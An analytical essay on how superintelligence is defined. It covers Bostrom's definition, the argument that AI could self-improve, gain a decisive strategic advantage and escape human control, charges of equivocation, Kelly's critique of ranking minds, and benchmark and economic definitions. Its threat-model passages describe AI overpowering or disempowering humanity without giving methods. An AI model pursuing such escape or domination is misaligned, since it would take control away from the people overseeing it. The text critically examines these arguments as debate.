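# Task-based definitions of superintelligence and the charge of equivocation

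## What superintelligence means and what is in dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, most likely an AI, that would far outdo humans at almost every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word a standard term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that such an AI could escape human control and that humanity might not survive it. Disagreements about the danger often start with disagreements about the word. Some people think it has no coherent meaning, while others accept that it has one but deny that anything alarming follows from it.

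### Narrow systems and AGI

A narrow AI system works in one domain. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, but it could not write a letter or add up a bill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set the bar at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. The second definition is much more demanding, since the median adult can neither read a chest X-ray nor prove a theorem in topology.

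An AGI need not resemble an artificial person either. Genewein and colleagues note that current models already surpass humans in many respects but are not general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), doubt that people will necessarily recognise AGI when someone builds it, partly because the concept is imprecise.

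### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ..." (quoted in Müller and Cannon 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). His earlier definitions were similar. The 1997 version, quoted in a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom (2009), a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, required a superintelligence to be general and to beat the best human minds by a wide margin "in every significant cognitive domain".

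The comparison becomes less specific over the years, going from the best brains to just "humans". But every version concerns how well a mind performs across a range of fields, and none mentions IQ or any other single measure. Bostrom's definition therefore already has the form of a task-based definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it beats a stated human baseline, by a stated margin, on a stated set of tasks. The human baseline is the people the system competes with, including their number, skill, time and tools. Bostrom's wording includes a baseline, a margin and a set of tasks, but specifies them only loosely. "Humans" could mean one person with a pencil or a research institute with a year to spare. "Greatly" has no number attached, "virtually all" permits exceptions without saying which, and "of interest" leaves open whose interest counts.

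Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) somewhat more tightly, as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They exclude AlphaGo by name, along with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

Bostrom's definition explicitly leaves open how a superintelligence works internally and whether it has conscious experience. It also doesn't require a system to improve itself, gain power or choose its own goals. Other definitions do include such things. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* defines an ASI as a system that surpasses humans in virtually all domains and can potentially set its own goals. Under Bostrom's wording, a machine that answered nearly every question better than any person, but did nothing between questions,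 would seem to qualify.

### The argument for catastrophe

Most of the worry about superintelligence comes from an argument with several steps. It has many versions, and a short one runs as follows.

1. People will build AI that surpasses humans at cognitive tasks.
2. This AI will improve itself rapidly.
3. The AI, or whoever holds it, will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The AI's goals may conflict with ours.

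Conclusion: AI may cause a catastrophe that the rest of humanity cannot prevent.

As Müller and Cannon describe the usage, a catastrophe is very large and lasting damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. Their own reconstruction of the argument is shorter. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Splitting the first premise into premises 1 to 3 makes it easier to see how much must be shown to get from building a very capable machine to losing control of the world to it.

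Premise 2 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each advance helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for it in 1965. In Bostrom's 2009 essay, the process begins with a "seed AI", a machine advanced enough to design a smarter version of itself. That version designs a smarter one still, each cycle takes less time than the last, and within weeks or even hours the result is a radical superintelligence.

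The word "rapidly" matters in premise 2 because a feedback loop can exist without producing runaway growth. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already produces better training data for the next generation of AI, which is a modest loop. They separate exponential growth, where the growth rate stays constant, from hyperbolic growth, where the rate rises with the quantity that is growing. If an AI's ability doubles every twelve months, it doubles twice in two years. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the periods add up to twenty-four months, so on paper the AI's ability doubles infinitely many times in the same two years. No physical process does this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then, though nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

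Accounts of the intelligence explosion also differ on when superintelligence appears. Good's machine already far surpasses every human when the explosion starts, whereas Bostrom's seed AI need only be roughly at human level, and superintelligence is the result. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to satisfy on some accounts than on others.

In premise 3, "decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have won the whole world in the year 1000 might win very little today. Historical examples are disputed. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred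 men brought down empires of millions. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The same reader also suggested the brief American monopoly on the atom bomb, but met the objection that the Soviet Union had already survived losing far more to the German invasion than a few bombs could have destroyed.

A catastrophe does not require world domination, since an AI could wreck civilisation and perish with it. The argument usually includes world domination anyway, because it explains why nobody could intervene and put things right.

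Premise 4 relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is true, an AI that surpasses humans at cognitive tasks will not necessarily have good intentions. Because the premise is only that goals *may* conflict, the conclusion is about risk. Where a government or company keeps control of its AI, the goals that matter are those of the government or company.

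### The dispute

Critics can object to the term "superintelligence" itself. In a parenthetical remark in an essay about other things, Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a basic premise of their position that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Suppose superintelligence means having a very large amount of a single quantity called intelligence. If no such quantity exists, the definition is incoherent. It would be like asking who has the most athleticism without saying whether sprinters or weightlifters have more of it. Suppose instead that it means performing far above the human level at everything that matters. This definition is coherent, but nothing could meet it if skilled people with good tools have left little room for improvement at some of those tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting elections is such a task.

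Defenders answer by defining superintelligence through tasks. People can test whether a machine writes better software than a professional programmer, or finds more errors in a contract than a lawyer, without a universal scale of intelligence. Repeating the comparison over enough kinds of work gives "better than humans at nearly all of it" a meaning that people can check. Some versions of this definition use the work that people pay for, while others use the tasks that would matter most in a struggle for power, such as planning, persuasion and weapons research. A related answer describes *how* a mind might outdo ours. *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading group, summarises the three forms Bostrom distinguishes: doing what a human does but faster, combining many smaller intellects, or managing intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

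The critics' reply accepts the definition but denies that it implies runaway growth or world domination. In a hypothetical world, an AI outperforms human experts at nearly every desk job. It drafts better contracts, reads scans more accurately and writes better code, and twenty rival companies sell access to something just as good. Its makers use it to improve their next model, but progress speeds up only a little before settling, because experiments still take months and chips still come from the same few factories. In this world, premise 1 is true but premises 2 and 3 are false. The description is consistent, so outperforming people at tasks does not by itself imply either outcome. This doesn't show that such a world is likely, and a defender may well think it is not.

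Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own technical design. This view distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do at a task, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People often conflate the two in ordinary speech. Premise 1 is about capability, and premise 3 is about power.

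### Where the word could shift

The argument commits the fallacy of equivocation if "superintelligence" means "better than humans at tasks" in the defense of premise 1 but "able to grow without limit and overpower everyone" in premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equivocating argument as one that exploits a term that occurs at least twice and changes its meaning in between. *Equivocation*, a teaching page from Texas State University, gives the example that noisy children are a real headache, and two aspirin will make a headache go away, so two aspirin will make noisy children go away.

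Both premises about headaches are true as people normally mean them, but the conclusion doesn't follow because one premise is about a nuisance and the other is about a pain in the head. Using a single meaning throughout makes one of the premises false, since noisy children are not a pain in the head and aspirin does not cure nuisances. Any argument can be tested this way by replacing a word with its definition everywhere it occurs, then checking whether each premise is still believable and whether the conclusion still follows.

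The step from premise 1 to premise 2 in the numbered argument is an obvious place to apply the charge of equivocation. Bostrom's 2009 essay begins by using "intelligence" for a whole "panoply of cognitive capacities", among them creativity, social intuition and wisdom. A few paragraphs later, the improved seed AI "uses its greater intelligence to improve itself even further", which makes intelligence sound like a single quantity whose growth leads to more growth. "Greater intelligence" can also be read innocently, as short for greater skill at designing AI. That skill may be all that premise 2 requires. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, the only domains necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion are the ones that concern increasing intelligence. But then premises 1 and 2 are about different things. An AI could surpass people at law, medicine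 and music but be mediocre at AI research, the skill that self-improvement depends on, and still count as a superintelligence because the definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. An AI could also be brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else, and so start the loop of self-improvement without being a superintelligence.

The step to premise 3 risks a different error, which is to infer power from capability. Bostrom writes in the same essay that superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than we are. That follows if inventing is one of the domains in the definition. He adds that it could quickly develop many theoretically possible technologies, from molecular manufacturing to weapons of all kinds. This does not follow from the definition, because it also depends on laboratories, materials and how long the tests take. Genewein and colleagues,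 who take the prospect of ASI seriously, warn against the same inference. They say that even AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be sure it would cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

Premise 4 is disputed separately. Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals, while the claim that AI will escape control requires a broader, human-like intelligence that could also reflect on its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises.

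If an argument shifts between two meanings of "superintelligence", its defender can repair it by stating a bridge premise, which links superiority at tasks to some further property. To reach premise 2, the defender might add that an AI better than human researchers at AI research will speed up that research faster than the remaining problems get harder. For premise 3, the defender might add that a lead of a few months in such research would be enough to overpower every rival. "Superintelligence" can then keep one meaning throughout the argument, and the disagreement becomes whether the added premises are true.

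## Can machines and humans be ranked by intelligence at all?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. Minds that differ along many dimensions do not fall into a single ranking.

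Conclusion: "Smarter than humans" has no meaning.

### The missing ladder

Kelly thinks that most technical people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end, and a superintelligence far beyond the loud end. He compares this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. No such ladder exists, because every species alive today, including bacteria, comes from an equally long line of successful reproduction.

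He then asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking, because zoologists have many measures for different types of cognition but no overall measure of intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any human.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more cautious version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that intelligence is not well defined, especially as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale. They consider power, rather than intelligence, the property that matters. They point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, so in a sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with people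 without technology.

These critics all accept comparisons on a single task. Kelly says that a calculator exceeds us at arithmetic, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that machines dramatically outperform us at chess. The critics object to combining such comparisons into one overall ranking.

### Ranking without a common scale

Premise 1 is hard to deny, at least for comparisons between different kinds of mind. Premise 2 is ambiguous. It is true if it means that *some* pairs of minds cannot be ranked, but the conclusion requires that *no* pair can be ranked, which is false.

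The reason is dominance. One system dominates another on a set of tasks if it is at least as good on every task in the set and better on at least one. In symbols, if *m<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>i</sub>* are the machine's and the human's scores on task *i*, the machine dominates when *m<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *h<sub>i</sub>* for every *i* and *m<sub>i</sub>* > *h<sub>i</sub>* for at least one. Here are some invented scores:

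| Task | Human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found in contracts (out of 100) | 70 | 90 | 95 |
| Faulty programs repaired (out of 50) | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Photographs in which all objects are counted correctly (out of 20) | 19 | 20 | 8 |

System A beats the human on all three tasks. Each comparison stays within its own row, so we don't have to decide how many repaired programs are worth one contract error, or whether the three tasks measure a single underlying thing. System A also ranks higher under any set of positive weights.

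System B beats the human on only two of the three tasks, so which one ranks higher depends on how the tasks are weighted. Converted to percentages, the human scores 70, 60 and 95, and B scores 95, 90 and 40. With equal weights, both average 75. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight evenly, B wins when counting objects gets less than a third of the total weight, and the human wins when it gets more. Someone hiring for a law firm and someone hiring for a warehouse could reasonably choose different weights without either being mistaken about intelligence.

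Dominance therefore gives a partial ranking, which orders some pairs but not others. It does not order A and B either, although A is superhuman on this list and B is not. Kelly's eight animals may well be unrankable in the same way, but "smarter" can still be meaningful for other pairs.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to Kelly that a machine could exceed humans on all the relevant dimensions, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's strict standards. He adds that this reply concedes more than it needs to. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so humans do not exceed chimpanzees on every dimension. By Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would then be meaningless too, yet chimpanzees still survive only because humans allow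 it. The example works against Kelly, but it also shifts the discussion from who is smarter to who has power over whom. A critic like Kapoor could accept all of this and respond that the dispute was never about ranking.

Kelly has a second claim that is easy to confuse with the first. He predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that no one entity will do everything we do better. This is a prediction that System A would refute, so it already assumes that "better than humans at everything" means something. His reason is that engineers always face trade-offs, and a mind that does everything cannot match specialised ones at their own jobs. (The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical relative of this idea.)

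Even if that is right, a general machine might still match or beat humans at every task. A lorry's design trades speed against load, yet it is faster than a person on foot and carries more. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) proves a version of the trade-off for AI training. With a finite budget, prioritising one capability can come at the expense of others, unless they share enough structure that progress on one helps the rest. Because the trade-off also depends on the size of the budget, a developer with ten times as much might improve on every task at once.

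### The supersized machines

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues parodied the reasoning behind premise 2 a few weeks before Kelly published his essay. Their paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on 1 April 2017, offered seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In a footnote, they concede that some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

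Their second argument is the closest to Kelly's. They argue that "human-level largeness" is unclear, since it could mean having the same height as an average person, the same volume, the same weight, or perhaps the same logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many possible measures, and people who speak of supersized machines have no particular one in mind. Future machines will therefore be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, as they are today. Another argument is that humans can already be any size, since they can stand on chairs or put on thick sweaters.

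Scott Alexander uses the parody against Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress. He adds that it is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or how to classify a black hole a millimetre across with the mass of a planet. But he argues that such cases are rare and that a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Similarly, he argues, there may be no fact about whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

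This refutes the inference from "there are many measures and no official one" to "the comparison is meaningless", since a word can be useful even if its boundaries are vague. But the parody cannot show that intelligence, like size, has clear extreme cases. The jumbo jet is an easy case because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person. The dimensions of size are also geometrically related, so things much longer than a person are usually heavier too. Nothing comparable guarantees that a mind far better than ours at proving theorems will also be better at judging whether a colleague is upset.

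Mozart may not have been better than a tree shrew at every task, since the shrew could well have been better at finding insects in leaf litter. He still ranks higher because he was better at nearly everything else, and only absurd weights on the tasks would reverse the ranking. This depends on a judgement about which tasks matter, but hardly anyone would dispute it. Whether a machine will ever surpass us as broadly as Mozart surpassed the shrew is an empirical question.

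The analogy is weaker still for another of the seven arguments, that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in earnest that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. A person standing beside a crane always adds volume, but a person working with a machine may not improve its performance. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If the person overrules the program, the pair may well play worse than the program alone.

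### Uneven abilities in current models

Current AI models are hard to rank by dominance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes their performance as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, often close together, so a model can answer one prompt correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a similar-looking one.

A Google DeepMind test from November 2026 illustrates the contrast. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. It also reports how 18 models did on elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, across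 repeated runs and closely related versions of the same prompt. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test.

The researchers selected for weak spots, keeping a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but a single real loss is enough to rule out dominance.

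Models trail humans by more on other visual tests. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests the quick inferences people draw from visual clues, humans passed 93.1% of the time and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models available in mid-2026, scored 10.6%.

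*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested a broader set of abilities and found that the best language model beat all three groups of human participants on nine of thirteen cognitive functions. This model resembles System B, and Alexander's snake more than his jumbo jet, because it is ahead on most tasks and behind on some, and can't be ranked against humans until someone chooses how to weight the tasks.

AI models are easier to rank against each other than against humans. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape but differed in overall level. All tended to be strong in language and factual memory and weak in planning. When two profiles have the same shape, the higher one scores higher on every dimension, so a single number loses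 little information.

A model's score on a general index of AI capabilities may not show how it compares with people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its general capabilities index.

Machines can also improve quickly at tasks they do badly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player gets no rules and no stated goal and must work out both by acting. Its score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people who are also new to the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The best verified score by a frontier model on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's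 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7%. A machine's failure to achieve dominance today is therefore weak evidence for Kelly's prediction that no machine ever will.

### What a task-based definition has to specify

A definition needs a list of tasks whether it uses dominance or weights. Adding a task can end a system's dominance over humans, and the way the list is divided can change the system's score. The DeepMind researchers began with five broad areas of elementary failure and ended with 23 separate abilities. Suppose a system beats people at all but two of the 23, both of them visual. It would be superhuman at 91% of the abilities but at only four of the five areas, or 80%. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" avoids explicit weights, but counting domains is a way of weighting them. Weights are unnecessary only if the system wins on every task listed.

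Requiring a large margin brings back a problem that dominance had avoided. System A beats the human at counting objects by 20 photographs to 19, which is hardly what anyone means by "greatly exceeds". The maximum is 20, so no system could greatly exceed the human on this measure. A definition that requires a large margin needs a measure for each task on which a system can do much better than the human, such as the time taken or the difficulty of the hardest problem solved. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that a system matched or beat the human baseline's efficiency on every level, so it does not show how far ahead the system is.

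The baseline has to specify the test conditions as well as the people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. The software around a model can matter just as much. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with a different setup. Tools can also raise the human baseline. If the baseline is people who may use the same AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, a machine could outperform every unaided person at every task and still not count as superhuman.

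## Definitions by breadth of tasks and economic value

Published definitions of AGI and superintelligence differ in five main ways. The *task set* is the work on which the machine is compared with humans. *Coverage* is how much of that work it must do better than humans, and *margin* is how much better it must be, and than which humans. Some definitions also limit *cost*, because a machine that costs $10,000 per hour of bookkeeping would not replace bookkeepers. Some also require *autonomy*, the ability to work without a person directing and checking each step.

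Most definitions, including Bostrom's, leave at least one of these vague. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds the same fault in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". People who agree about every test result can therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### Five definitions compared

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts systems into levels from "emerging" to "superhuman" and classes a general system at the top level as a superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, describes what its signatories want governments to prohibit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*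 (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide mental work into prediction (working out what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). The table compares these with the definition of ASI in DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*.

| Source | Term defined | Task set | Coverage | Margin | Cost | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | Economically valuable work | Most | Outperforms humans | No limit | "Highly autonomous" |
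| *Levels of AGI*, top level | Superintelligence | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | A wide range | Outperforms every human | No limit | Graded separately |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Cognitive tasks | Essentially all | Significantly outperforms all humans | No limit | Not mentioned |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence | Prediction and steering | Almost every kind of problem that leaves room for a large improvement on humans | Much better than any human | No limit | Not mentioned |
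| Genewein and colleagues | Superintelligence (ASI) | Tasks and domains of human interest and activity | Virtually all | Outperforms large groups of experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time | No limit | Not mentioned |

Of the definitions in this section, only the one in OpenAI's charter is for AGI, but its bar is far above the median human that Genewein and colleagues use for AGI. A machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work has to be better than electricians at wiring and accountants at accounting. The charter also counts physical work, which the Statement on Superintelligence leaves out, so an AI without a good robot body could meet the Statement's definition of superintelligence before it met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

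None of the five definitions limits cost, but researchers who survey experts often include a cost limit by asking when machines will do tasks both better and more cheaply than human workers. This matters because computing is quickly getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A system could therefore fail a definition with a cost limit today and meet it in 2036 with the same abilities.

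Aguilera Briones grades several families of AGI definition as possible public standards. The charter's definition gets a "partial" on all five criteria: whether people can test it, how general it is, how clearly it treats autonomy, how precisely it specifies the comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. *Levels of AGI* does better on generality and autonomy because it treats each as a separate scale. One person did all the grading, and some of the grades are debatable. For example, the charter's definition seems clearer about autonomy than "partial" suggests, since it begins with the words "highly autonomous", although it doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be.

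### A system that wins nine tasks in ten

Suppose an AI outperforms the best human specialist at 90% of the kinds of task employers pay for, and does badly at the other 10%. Does it outperform humans at "most economically valuable work"?

By number of tasks, it obviously does. By wages, the answer depends on how much employers spend on the tasks it fails. Let *r* be the average amount they spend on a failed task divided by the average amount they spend on a task the AI wins. Then the AI's share of all pay is

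0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*r*).

If the AI wins nine tasks in ten, its share of the pay is 90% when *r* is 1, 75% when *r* is 3, 50% when *r* is 9, and 43% when *r* is 12. A ratio that high is plausible, because a task like looking after patients on a hospital ward takes up far more paid hours than a task like checking expense claims.

The charter's definition therefore covers this AI if it is autonomous enough and *r* is below 9, or if we simply count tasks. The AI probably also reaches the top level in *Levels of AGI* if it can learn new skills, since 90% of paid tasks is a wide range.

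Whether the AI meets the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence depends on which tasks it fails at. It might still outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks if it fails only at physical tasks, such as plumbing and physiotherapy, but not if it also fails at managing a building project or teaching a class of ten-year-olds. The AI falls short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because that requires beating a large, well-organised group of specialists, not just the best one.

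Yudkowsky and Soares's definition gives an odder result. It makes an exception for problems that leave little room for improvement on humans. This is reasonable, because a machine that can only draw at noughts and crosses could still be superintelligent. The exception also means that if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nothing could far outdo skilled people at forecasting elections, a superintelligence would not have to. But it also covers tasks that people do nearly perfectly and current AI often gets wrong, such as counting objects in photographs. Read literally, the definition could apply to an AI that was very bad at all of these tasks.

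### Paid work as the set of tasks

Wages also change once the AI starts work. In the simplest case, *r* is 1 and the AI's tasks make up $90 of every $100 that employers spend on labour. Suppose employers switch to the AI for those tasks, and the amount they pay people for them falls by 95%, to $4.50. If they still pay people $10 for everything else, the AI's tasks now account for only 31% of human pay. Measured by current wages, the AI's share of economically valuable work has fallen from most of it to less than a third, although its abilities have not changed. People will also find new kinds of paid work, and the AI may be bad at some of them.

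One remedy is to define the threshold by the jobs of a fixed year. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold from forecasting and risk research, under which AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers use it for them. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from changing, but the list of roles goes out of date, and by 2045 people may care as little about the jobs of 2025 as we do about those of 1925.

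*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) criticises such definitions more broadly. It distinguishes definitions by whether an AI must *do* tasks or *learn* them, and by whether their scope is anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Definitions based on paid work have the narrowest scope. The paper objects that a chosen subset of tasks isn't general, that humans are specialised rather than general, and that humans can't do many valuable tasks. It also argues that nobody could finish testing an AI against OpenAI's definition, because the list of benchmarks would keep growing.

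The complaint about generality applies mostly to the "G" in AGI. A task-based definition of superintelligence needs a broad set of tasks, but it doesn't need humans to be general in any deeper sense, so a machine that outdoes us at everything we do would meet it even if we are specialists. The complaint about testing is more serious. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also fill gaps in our abilities. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This measure handles new kinds of work better, because an AI that learns fast does not need to have practised them. But somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and "important" is no more precise than "economically valuable".

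Aguilera Briones makes a different objection, that economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine can replace workers because it is cheap, as self-service tills do, without matching their thinking, and it can match human thinking at tasks nobody is paid to do. Many tasks that could matter in a struggle for power, such as planning a coup, have no ordinary market wage, so even perfect wage data would give them almost no weight.

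Aguilera Briones also defends economic definitions on pragmatic grounds, since people care about AGI largely because of what it will do to work. If a machine does expert work across most occupations, workers, employers and finance ministers have a great deal to plan for, whether or not the machine counts as general. Paid work also provides some evidence of quality, since clients complain, refuse to pay or hire someone else. This defence is good if the aim is to predict unemployment, but weaker if the aim is to predict whether humans will lose control of AI, because wages measure what buyers want, and the abilities that matter for control may be quite different.

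### Measuring superiority at paid work

Benchmarks of paid work can give very different results for the same model. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's version with a human's, without knowing which was which. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of these comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

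The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, instead uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The evaluators asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects, and the best agent tested succeeded on 2.5%.

GPT-5 therefore looked fairly close to professionals on one test and far from them on the other. Part of the reason is that a GDPval task comes with instructions and reference files, and the AI hands in one piece of work. A freelance project may need dozens of steps and several kinds of file, and one corrupted video can ruin it. The Remote Labor Index is not a fair sample of paid work either, because it leans towards design and multimedia, at which the models of 2025 were weak. AI has improved a lot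 since then, so these results are better evidence of how much the choice of test matters than of how good AI is now. But Hong's trial of newer models on Epoch AI's work shows that there is still a gap between doing tasks and doing a job.

Forecasts show the same gap between tasks and jobs. In the survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, AI experts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and even odds that labour would be fully automated by 2116. AI has moved too fast for those dates to be much use now, but the 69-year difference is odd, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. The experts may have thought that a job involves more than its tasks, or they may have just reacted to the wording.

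Averages can also hide failures. Suppose one AI scores 0.95 out of 1 in nine fields of work and 0.05 in the tenth, while another scores 0.75 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 0.86 to 0.75, but a company that needs all ten kinds of work would probably prefer the second.

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes a scale that penalises this kind of unevenness. It combines scores for ten broad abilities, including planning and memory, by taking their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If we apply this to the ten fields in the example, with equal weights, the uneven AI gets 0.71 and the steady one still gets 0.75. A zero in any field would make the overall score zero.

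Chojecki's measure of generality also sets a minimum score for each family of tasks and counts how many families reach it. An AI can't make up for being terrible at medicine by being even better at law. Failures within law can still go unnoticed, though, because the score for each family is an average. An AI that drafts 95 contracts perfectly and leaves the client's name out of another five could easily pass.

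### A definition with legal force

Even an exact test score may not settle whether an AI is a superintelligence, because a word like "most" in a definition could mean 51% or 95%. Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave their definitions coarse because they regard intelligence as a continuum and think a clear difference between AGI and ASI matters more than an exact boundary. That is reasonable in a report about how AI might develop, but a court has to decide which side of the boundary a particular system falls on.

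The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would give such a definition legal force. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that they issued before introducing the bill, define artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways:

- an AI system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to have such capabilities;
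- an AI system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

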